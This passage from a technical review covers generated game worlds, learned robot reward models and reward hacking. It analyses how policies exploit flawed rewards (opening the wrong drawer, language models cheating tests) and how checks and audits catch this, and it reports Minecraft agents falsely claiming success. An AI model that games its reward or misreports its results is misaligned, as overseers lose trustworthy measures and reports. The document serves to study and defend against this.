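3. Players that do nothing, only walk forward or press random keys rarely succeed. A teacher that shoots the blue targets rarely passes the check for the red ones.
4. In the real game engine, the teacher's success rate is within five percentage points of its rate in the Python copy.
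5. The recorded images are not blank and change during the episode.

If a game fails, the coding agent usually gets up to three rounds to repair it, for example by loosening or tightening the success condition. Liu and colleagues discard games in which shooting the wrong targets counts as success.

The third test would catch a check that only counts hits, because the teacher that shoots blue targets would pass it. It would also catch a layout program that often places no red targets, because a player that does nothing would then succeed. But it could miss a check that accepts shooting everything in sight, since none of the test players does that or holds down the fire button. The tests are also weak at detecting a misunderstanding shared by the scene, the teacher and the check, because one agent writes all three. If the code labelled a target "red" but the game displayed it as orange, the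 teacher and the check would still be consistent with each other because both would use the label. The fifth test would miss this because it does not compare the images with the instruction. Loosening the success condition until the teacher passes could also cause a real failure to be counted as a success.

People make similar mistakes when writing checks for robot simulators. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines such checks, including one that reported success while a mouse was still hanging in the air.

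### Training on generated games

Liu and colleagues used the success checks to select demonstrations rather than to provide a reward for reinforcement learning. They kept only the episodes in which the teacher succeeded and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate them from screen images. This model, Script2Play, learned from 123 hours of play in 41 generated Roblox games and 27 hours in Minecraft, with no human gameplay.

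On OpenHA, a set of Minecraft tasks, Script2Play succeeded in 69.6% of attempts. The best earlier policy trained on games reached 64.5% with about 22,000 hours of data, and Gemini 4 Argon, a much larger general model, reached 82.7%. In a more controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 8.7 hours of human play and another on 8.7 hours of scripted play. The copy trained on scripted play scored 10 to 18 percentage points higher on Minecraft tasks that were not in the training data.

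Performance depended heavily on which tasks the training games contained. Liu and colleagues trained policies on different mixtures of Roblox games and tested them in games built with another engine. Policies trained without any shooting games scored zero in a shooting game. Adding running and jumping games to a mixture of combat and dodging games lowered the score in a survival game from 0.81 to 0.43, because the policies kept running forward and fell. The coding agent wrote the games for Script2Play, but the researchers decided which skills were useful and set the proportions themselves, after surveying popular games and the tasks in public benchmarks.

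Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, used reinforcement learning instead. They built 16 small 2D and 3D worlds that cover aiming, combat, driving, navigation and menus, with rewards computed from the game state. Hitting a target earns 1 point, for example, while crafting a requested item earns 3. With such different scales, the worlds that pay the most could dominate training. Ouyang and colleagues therefore adjust each action's advantage $A$, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected, using the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the advantages in the same world $e$:

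$$\tilde A=\frac{A-\mu_e}{\sqrt{\sigma_e^2+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. After this step, an unusually good action counts about equally in every world, even if the worlds use different reward scales.

Training for 200 rounds of 256 episodes raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model on 300 Minecraft tasks from 10.5% to 38.3%, although Minecraft was not among the 16 worlds. The programs that check these tasks were not used in training, so this is stronger evidence of learning than a score from the judge that supplied the reward. Success rose from 12.5% to 52.3% on combat tasks, but only from 6.6% to 10.4% on harvesting tasks. Five of the 16 worlds involve combat, and none involves mining or harvesting.

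A scripted player can also give feedback on the agent's own attempts. In *Apprentice* (2026), scripted players read the game's internal state to choose the best action. They first provide demonstrations, then evaluate the agent step by step, including in situations that never came up in the demonstrations. This gives dense feedback without a VLM, but somebody has to write a competent player for each game.

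Google DeepMind's website still listed SIMA 2 as its SIMA agent in early November 2026. A notable game result from the company since SIMA 2 came from general coding agents that it had not built for games. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents divided the work among themselves, chose their own intermediate goals and won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

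These agents needed no reward because they wrote programs and kept notes instead of updating a policy. They also read the game's state as text, without using the screen. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes this kind of access from playing with a keyboard and mouse, which is how SIMA 2 plays.

The run also shows the value of checking the agents' claims against an outside source. One agent's program falsely reported a success, and the agent corrected the report two minutes later. Another agent burned to death while carrying valuable items and reported one second later that it was returning with them. Faldor and colleagues relied on the server's log to confirm the final victory.

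### Training inside generated video

A learned world model such as Genie 3 predicts the next images from the previous ones and the agent's actions. It can produce a kitchen or a forest without anyone writing code, but it has no variable that stores whether a drawer is open. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that, according to Google, Genie 3 also has no information about the agent's goal. The reward therefore has to come from the generated video.

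*WorldGym* (2025) uses a world model trained on robot videos to generate what a policy's actions would lead to. GPT-4o then judges from a selection of the frames whether the task succeeded. Either model can be wrong. If the gripper would slip off a real handle but the generated drawer opens anyway, GPT-4o will reward a failure even if it judges the video correctly.

Suppose the world model shows success for a fraction $h$ of the attempts that would fail in reality, and failure for a fraction $m$ of those that would succeed. If the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of the successes it sees and $f$ of the failures, the combined rates are

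$$t'=(1-m)\,t+m f,\qquad f'=(1-h)\,f+h\,t$$

With $t=0.9$, $f=0.05$ and $h=m=0.1$, the true-positive rate falls to about 0.82 and the false-positive rate rises to 0.135. For a policy that succeeds in 5% of attempts, the share of rewarded attempts that would really succeed drops from 49% to 24%. A better judge can't correct this because the errors are already in the video.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) found such errors in existing video models, which follow the robot's actions imprecisely, particularly in attempts that narrowly fail. Its own world model predicts a success-or-failure reward together with the images. After the policy trains in the generated video, its new attempts are used to correct the world model before the next round. These corrections matter because the policy changes during training and reaches situations that were not in the world model's original training data. Two rounds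 raised success on two real-robot tasks by 36.7% and 26.6%.

*VLAW* (2026) also alternates between improving the policy and improving the world model. It reports consistent gains on tasks with a lot of physical contact, though in only five categories. *WMPO* (2025) trains a policy entirely in generated video, with a small separate reward model, and outperformed methods without a world model both in simulation and on a real robot. Tests on real robots are especially informative because a policy that had only learned to exploit errors in the generated video would fail them.

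A world model can also help compute the reward without serving as the training environment. *NORA-1.5* (2025) uses one to predict whether a proposed action would bring the robot closer to its goal. It combines this prediction with a score for how closely the action matches a demonstrated one, and trains the policy to prefer actions that score higher.

Generated worlds also limit how long a task can last. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 with more realistic physics and human movement. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new model can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, but that longer sessions can still contain visual inconsistencies. Two minutes is enough for a task such as walking to a mushroom, but SIMA 2 had an hour to build its shelter in ASKA.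 If an object changed or vanished during a longer task, the judge could wrongly penalize or reward the agent for an error in the world.

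## Checking a generated reward before training, and repairing it

Before training a policy, a developer can test a generated reward on recorded episodes and measure how often its scores are right. But during training, the policy learns to do whatever scores highly, so a scoring mistake that was rare in the recordings can become common, as in the earlier example of a gripper that blocks the camera.

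According to *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward with low prediction error can still lead to high regret after training. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the policy that training produces.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded attempts at opening a drawer. The generated reward scores 999 of them correctly but gives one strange failure a 1 instead of a 0. The reward's mean absolute error is only 0.001, but a policy that repeats this failure in every episode would earn the maximum reward without ever opening the drawer.

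The recordings usually come from the policy that training starts from, which *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the base policy. A reward that agrees closely with the true reward in situations this policy often reaches can disagree completely in situations the policy rarely or never reaches. A test on the policy's recordings includes few or none of those situations, but training can lead the policy into them.

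*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, giving all behaviour the same score. No useful reward is therefore safe for every policy, so a developer has to check what a reward will do to the specific starting policy.

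### A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer

In the nut-and-peg task by Gumbsch and colleagues, reward hacking was easy to notice because the reward rose while success stayed at zero. Luo and colleagues found a case that is harder to notice because the success rate rises as well.

Luo and colleagues gave a simulated arm the instruction "open the middle drawer" while the drawer above it was already partly open. An episode counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further. The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. Each training run lasted 5,040 episodes, with one reward per episode. They then ran each policy on the same 512 test episodes and classified the outcomes using the simulator's state, which the reward models did not receive.

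| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| How far the middle drawer opened, from simulator state | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Both figures rose in all five Robometer runs. When the reward was the simulator's own measure, the ground truth, the change in wrong-object failures was too small to distinguish from zero. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern. Over all eight runs, the rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the ground truth. The task, starting policy and learning algorithm were the same, so the reward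 caused the difference.

The published recipe adds progress rewards and ends an episode when Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, the probability passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also did so earlier in the wrong-object failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in the successes.

Luo and colleagues then built a matching cabinet and ran the policies on a physical arm without further training. Each condition had 120 trials:

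| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures (95% interval about 4 to 25), so the direction of the effect on the physical robot is clear, but its size is uncertain.

### Why the usual checks passed

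A developer might trust a reward if it separates successes from failures in recordings and if the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, so a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. The failures consist of $n_1$ wrong-object failures and $n_2$ others, such as episodes in which the arm never moved a drawer far. Every comparison of a success with a failure involves one of these two groups. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the AUROCs of successes against each group, the overall AUROC is their weighted average:

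$$a=\frac{n_1a_1+n_2a_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others. The AUROC was 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539, little better than guessing, against the wrong-object failures:

$$\frac{72\times0.539+352\times0.914}{72+352}\approx0.850$$

The overall AUROC is a poor measure of performance on the smaller group. It would still have been about 0.76 if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success. Something close to this happened with a second policy, which had already been trained partly on learned rewards, on a different drawer layout. Across every episode from that experiment, the AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 against wrong-object failures, so Robometer usually ranked opening the wrong drawer above opening the right one.

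To find out why, Luo and colleagues kept the videos and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", every group of drawer episodes averaged below 0.02, so Robometer's score does depend on the requested action. But with "open the top drawer", episodes where the arm opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those where it opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. The score hardly depended on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness. Liang and colleagues had published examples in which Robometer's progress score stayed low when a robot didn't follow the instruction, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how often it does.

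The rising success rate also hid the problem. *Correlated Proxies* counts training as reward hacking only if the policy ends up with less true reward than the base policy. If the true reward measures only whether the middle drawer opens, the Robometer policies improved, so their training wasn't reward hacking by this definition. It could be if the true reward also penalized opening other drawers.

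### How training changes the mix of outcomes

A standard formula explains why successes and wrong-object failures rose together. Many training methods reward the policy for scoring highly but penalise it for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in the probabilities they give to episodes. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

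$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the start, and a small $\beta$ lets it change more. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau}\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\tau$ is an episode and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing $\pi_0$ in terms of $\pi_\beta$ turns the objective into

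$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies give every episode the same probability. The best policy is therefore $\pi_\beta$, which multiplies the starting probability of each episode by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales.

The table applies this rule to the drawer task, assuming every episode in a group has the group's average Robometer score. The values of $\beta$ are only examples.

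| Outcome | Average score | Share at the start | Share with $\beta=0.5$ | Share with $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 30% | 61% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 23% | 37% |
| Other failure | about 0.18 | 68.7% | 47% | 2% |

With $\beta=0.5$, the rule multiplies the share of successes by about 3.6, wrong-object failures by 3.4 and other failures by 1.4 before rescaling. After rescaling, wrong-object failures grow along with successes, even though successes score higher, and other failures shrink. The actual shares after training on Robometer were similar, at about 27% successes, 25% wrong-object failures and 48% other failures.

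When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$. With $\bar r_c$ for the average score of outcome $c$, $\bar r$ for the average over all episodes, and $p_0(c)$ for the starting share, the new share is then approximately

$$p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Wrong-object failures average 0.61, far above the overall average of 0.32. This rule compares them with all the episodes they could replace, most of which are clumsy failures, whereas AUROC compares them only with successes.

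Matched episodes from the second drawer layout show the same shift. Luo and colleagues ran the policies from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 189 episodes changed from other kinds of failure to wrong-object failures, and 302 changed from those other kinds of failure to successes. Only 45 changed from successes to wrong-object failures.

Stronger optimisation can also lower the success rate. As $\beta$ shrinks, the outcome depends more on which episodes score highest and less on the averages. In a more restricted experiment, the policy stayed fixed and training could only choose among 24 random-noise inputs to it. In one run, training with GRPO on Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

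Luo and colleagues compared the rule's predictions with 26 results from these restricted experiments, covering both the drawer task and a cube-stacking task. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for successes. They chose $\beta$ to match the rise in reward that each run had achieved, so a developer could not choose it this way before training. But the simpler comparison of averages doesn't need $\beta$. In the drawer experiments with Robometer, its correlation with the change in wrong-object failures was 0.80, compared with only 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

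### A check before training

The comparison of averages requires only episodes from the starting policy, so a developer can make it before any training:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the episodes they compete with.

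In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can take the place of any other episode, so it is compared with the average over all episodes. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy chooses a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy is an alternative to stacking the right cube, and this failure needs a different comparison.

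Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks if a near-red decoy was in that position, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to 0%, as predicted. In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy low scores, which shifted the average in favour of the target's position, and wrong-object stacks again fell to 0%.

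The table gives the check's full record. The last column shows how much more the learned reward changed wrong-object failures than a ground-truth reward did.

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing episodes | Flagged | Wrong-object failures, before → after | Difference from ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 points |
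| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 points |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 points |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% | +5.3 points |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% | 0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 points |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% | 0 |
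| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in second position | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% | 0 |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% | 0 |

The check was right in all nine cases. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer on the two drawer layouts, afterwards. The stacking results are the strongest evidence, because the same reward model and starting policy led to opposite outcomes when only the arrangement of the cubes changed. The nine cases are not independent, since they reuse two tasks and two reward models. The check also predicts only the direction of the change, not its size. The stacking case with the 69% result had one of the smaller gaps between the two averages.

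The check used between 120 and 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels automatically. On a physical robot, a person can label the videos by hand, which is feasible for one set of test episodes but not for every training episode. Robometer's scores for videos of the physical arm's starting policy averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have flagged the reward from real images too.

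### Putting the other objects back

A flagged reward needs a correction that lowers the scores of wrong-object failures without lowering the scores of successes. Luo and colleagues do this by changing the images the reward model receives. After each simulated episode, a program loads the saved simulator state for each of the eight frames, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, moves every other object back to its starting position, and renders the image again. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction.

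If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new images show it moving in front of a cabinet whose upper drawer stays shut. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Policies trained on the repaired reward gained 14.1 points in success, about as much as with the ground truth, but their rate of wrong-object failures did not clearly change. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object failures had risen to 69%, they disappeared, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

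The method needs a simulator because a camera cannot show what a scene would have looked like if one drawer had stayed shut. This means the method cannot correct a reward for a robot that learns only in a real kitchen. A simulator that can put objects back can often also check success directly, as it could in both of these tasks, so the repair would be most useful for simulated tasks where that check is hard to write. Someone also has to specify which objects the instruction names, and the method could go wrong when a robot has to move an unnamed object out of the way.

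Several simpler fixes failed:

| Attempted fix | Result |
|---|---|
| Training less | Wrong-object failures had already risen by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training on the second drawer layout, and kept rising along with success |
| Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction | Successes ranked below wrong-object failures in about 81% of comparisons |
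| Giving no reward if an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre | Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the original 88 had also nudged another drawer |
| Rendering the images again without moving anything back | Wrong-object failures still rose in both tasks |

The last of these was a control, and it shows that putting the objects back made the difference. The first is relevant to a more general remedy proposed in *Correlated Proxies*, which is to keep the policy close to the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. This can protect against unfamiliar behaviour that the reward overrates, but it does much less against a failure that the starting policy already produces in one episode out of seven.

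Labelled episodes can also be used to repair the reward. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier for the drawer task on 384 episodes labelled by the simulator. Using it as the reward on the second drawer layout raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's gave nearly the same result, so Robometer added little to the classifier. On a physical robot, people would have to provide those labels for each task.

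### What the check can miss

The experiments cover two simulated tasks and one physical cabinet, with one to eight training runs per reward. They include one kind of failure, which Luo and colleagues defined in advance. The check needs labels to compute the averages it compares, so it can't test for a failure that nobody has thought to label. For example, if the arm opened the correct drawer but cracked its front panel, the episode would count as a success.

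The starting policy must also produce the failure sometimes. The reweighting rule multiplies probabilities, so a behaviour that starts at zero stays there, but real training can create new behaviour. In four of the five drawer comparisons that Luo and colleagues report for full training, the rule predicted fewer wrong-object failures than the policies produced. With the ground-truth reward, for example, it predicted a fall of 2.5 points, but measured failures rose by 1.9 points.

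Evidence from another field also suggests that training can add failures. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images and compared their answers before and after training. With several rewards, hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers. They take this as a sign that training created new failures as well as leaving old ones uncorrected. The judge in this experiment was a larger VLM, which may have made mistakes.

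### Ensembles, extra checks and better negatives

A developer could combine several reward models in the hope that their mistakes differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse when this works. Suppose each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

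If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho=0.5$, averaging five judges is only as good as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and averaging a hundred is as good as averaging about two. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between judges but not the errors they share. Checking for disagreement doesn't expose shared errors either, because judges that make the same mistake agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal such mistakes, so detecting them requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

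In the drawer results, for example, the average of Robometer's and RoboReward-8B's scores would be about 0.78 for wrong-object failures and 0.56 over all episodes, so the check would flag the combination as well. Studies that Afrin and Shihab review found that ensembles often reduce reward hacking in language models, especially when the judges already differed before their reward training. This suggests combining judges that work in different ways, such as a video model and a program that reads the gripper's position, though no robot experiment covered here tests this.

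Adding a weak check can increase reward hacking. Yao and colleagues added a reward for mentioning visual evidence, which a program verified by looking for keywords. Hacking rose from 25.5% to 27.7% of answers in the smallest model, and it also rose in the three larger ones. When a VLM judged the evidence instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The VLM was tested on questions about charts and the keyword program on questions about safety, so the better verifier may not explain the whole difference. Larger models still hacked, but less often. With the crudest reward, the rate was 42.6% in a model with 2 billion parameters and 18.3% in one with 32 billion.

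Better training data would address the cause more directly. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on hard negatives that show the same action on another object in the scene. Robometer's training data already included videos paired with wrong instructions, but those instructions came from other episodes. A model can often reject such a pair because the actions differ, without learning to tell one drawer from another.

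Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, measured how much real failures help. They first compared three reward models with people's rankings of real robot attempts. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, and 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid, and all three models still gave it high rewards.

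They then gave one of the methods, GVL with GPT-5, examples of failure before it scored new videos:

| Examples in the prompt | Effect on ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of common failures | Little or none |
| Descriptions and real failure videos | About 8% better on simple tasks, where typical failures included grabbing the wrong object |
| Descriptions, videos and a score for each moment | About 10% better even on pouring and tool use |

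Tian and colleagues got the moment-by-moment scores by having GPT-5 score pairs of videos ten times and keeping the scores that agreed with a person's preference. Their results support collecting real failures, but they did not train a policy with the improved rewards. A higher ranking accuracy might still hide one group of failures, as Robometer's AUROC did.

### Auditing episodes during training

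Audits can catch failures that appear only after training has begun. In an audit, a person or a more reliable but more expensive program judges a sample of the episodes that the reward accepted. The evidence on how to audit comes from research on language models.

Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits according to a rule, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness during training, 95.2% were correct at the end, close to the 97.2% from auditing all of them. Their method uses the audits to make accepted errors less likely, and adjusts each update so that this correction doesn't slow the overall rise in accepted answers.

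Random audits did not work in an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained a model on programming problems with the GRPO algorithm, starting from a point where about a quarter of its answers cheated the tests. GRPO compares answers within a group, so the effect of a wrongly accepted answer depends on the rest of its group. If $k$ of $K$ answers pass and the rest get the same lower reward, the advantage of a passing answer is

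$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16 answers, a passing answer's normalized advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass. An accepted cheat therefore influences the policy by far the most when every other answer in its group fails. Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passing answers, checking about a third of all accepted answers at first. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps. When they audited groups in random order under the same budget rule, 36% to 52% of answers were still cheats late in training, and they needed about twice as many audits.

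The penalty for a caught cheat also mattered. An ordinary failure earned 0.5 and a pass earned 3.5. If a caught cheat also earned 0.5, a group containing only cheats and failures had equal rewards and gave the model no training signal. Li and colleagues instead gave caught cheats −2.5, as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it, and the model learned to avoid them. Together with the digit experiment, this suggests that random audits can be enough if the correction uses them well, while a simple fixed penalty needs a better choice of what to audit. Careful selection should help most at the start of a robot's training, because nearly every attempt fails then and a falsely accepted one stands out, but none of these studies tested this.

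Larger projects combine both ideas. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training two language models, describes how its developers regularly audit the agents' recorded attempts and use the results to fix the training environments. A separate grader sets the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before the algorithm compares the attempts. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training, but this figure excludes any the grader missed.

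The timing of audits also matters. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI agent searched training records to find when a model began to cheat. In the successful searches, the agent looked broadly across the run, found a suspicious pattern and then narrowed down when it had started. Comparing only the beginning and end of the run showed that the model cheated, but not when it began. Most of the cheats left obvious traces in the text, such as a repeated template. A robot that opens the wrong drawer leaves no such trace unless someone records which drawer it opened.

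Human auditors need a better view of the scene than the one used to compute the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment in which people watched a robot hand from one camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand appeared to be grasping the object when it was only between the camera and the object, so the robot learned to put it there instead of picking the object up. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

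## What each approach costs and what people still have to do

Audits, extra cameras and labelled test episodes all add to the cost of an automatic reward. For a short training run on one robot, it usually saves no money over human judging, because a person can judge every episode in under half an hour. It becomes worthwhile when training takes thousands of episodes, every step needs a score, or the robot has to practise unattended.

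The dollar costs below are based on round, illustrative prices of $30 an hour for a person who judges episodes and resets scenes, $100 an hour for an engineer, $3 an hour for a data-centre GPU, and 1 cent for a model's judgement of one episode. The numbers of episodes, training runs and queries come from the experiments unless marked as estimates.

### One-off costs

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on four Nvidia H200 GPUs for about two days, or about 192 GPU-hours and $580. This excludes the cost of earlier experiments and of recording the million episodes, most of which came from existing datasets. Marking where the task ended in sample recordings took at most two minutes per data source, or at most 72 minutes for the 36 sources the team lists.

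Robot data collected and labelled automatically needed more cleaning. One of Robometer's sources, SOAR, contains practice episodes in which a VLM chose the tasks and judged the results. Some tasks were impossible in the scene or already complete at the start, and some success labels were wrong. Liang and colleagues filtered the recordings with another VLM, which removed 45% of them.

Lee and colleagues checked RoboReward's test set by hand, which took about 24 hours at an estimated 30 seconds for each of the 2,831 examples they kept. Developers who download a published reward model avoid all these one-off steps.

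### Costs per task

Reward code takes almost no compute to run, but finding good code can take a lot. Eureka tries up to 400 rewards per task and trains a separate policy with each one that runs. Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 tasks, for a total of up to 11,600 candidates. They also trained five policies with each final reward to measure how good it was.

If one training run takes one GPU-hour, a full search of 400 runs costs $1,200. An engineer's month of 160 hours costs $16,000. ManiSkill's developers needed more than a month for their cabinet-door reward, so a full search would have been cheaper if each run took less than about 13 GPU-hours. For a reward that an engineer can write in a day, the search is cheaper only if each run takes less than 40 minutes of GPU time. In both cases, a person still has to write the fitness function.

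This kind of search is practical only in simulation. Robometer's training run on a physical robot took about 40 minutes for 10,000 steps. Repeating it for 400 candidates would take about 11 days without a break, with a person resetting the scene throughout.

A learned reward needs no search, but a developer should check it before training with it. Luo and colleagues' check for wrong-object failures used 2% to 10% as many episodes as one of their training runs. The check saves episodes on average if its chance of preventing a wasted run is higher than that percentage.

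### Costs per episode

RoboReward's robot trials lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so the robot completed at least 86 episodes. Adding 20 warm-up episodes brings the total to at least 106. At an estimated 10 seconds per judgement, a person could label 106 episodes in about 18 minutes, for about $9.

A VLM can judge an episode faster than that. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, present FIND, a system in which a VLM chooses a robot's next task and then compares images from before and after the attempt to decide whether it succeeded. They tested five models on 100 examples of each job:

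| Model | Correct task choices | Delay | Correct success judgements | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96% | 4.1 s | 100% | 2.6 s |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% | 4.4 s | 98% | 2.7 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96% | 7.3 s | 97% | 5.8 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 9.2 s | 95% | 6.4 s |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 33.5 s | 96% | 16.9 s |

In a six-hour run with GPT-5.6 Terra, the robot completed 456 episodes, or one every 47 seconds. If it waited for both answers in every episode, it spent about 51 minutes of the run waiting. Kimi K3 would have added about 50 seconds to each episode, roughly doubling the time the run needed.

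Scoring every step takes far more queries. Wu and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds for a plain score from their own reward models. At that speed, scoring 10,000 steps one at a time would take 58 minutes, longer than Robometer's whole training run. Liang and colleagues avoided this delay by letting the robot continue and adding the rewards to its stored experience later. Success detection can't be postponed like this because it determines when the episode ends.

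Simulators make the problem worse because they run many copies of a task at once. If 1,000 copies each run at 20 steps per second, they need 20,000 scores per second. Lee and colleagues cite the compute needed to run large reward models in parallel simulators as a reason their method, Reward Design Agent, generates reward code instead.

The table compares the main approaches on the same measures. "Est." marks an estimate.

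| Approach | Expert time per task | Human labels | Policy-training runs | Model queries | Delay per query | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person judges each episode, as in RoboReward's comparison | Under 1 hour (est.) | At least 106 | 1 | None | 10 s for the person (est.) | 30 minutes (est.) |
| Hand-written code | Over a month for cabinet doors | None | One per revision | None | None | None in simulation |
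| Eureka | A few hours for the fitness function (est.) | None | Up to 400 | Up to 400 | Only between training runs | None in simulation |
| General VLM as judge, as in FIND | 50 demonstrations, plus 1 hour of setup (est.) | 200 to test the VLM | 1 for eight tasks | 912 (est.) | 2.6 to 4.1 s | 6 hours for eight tasks |
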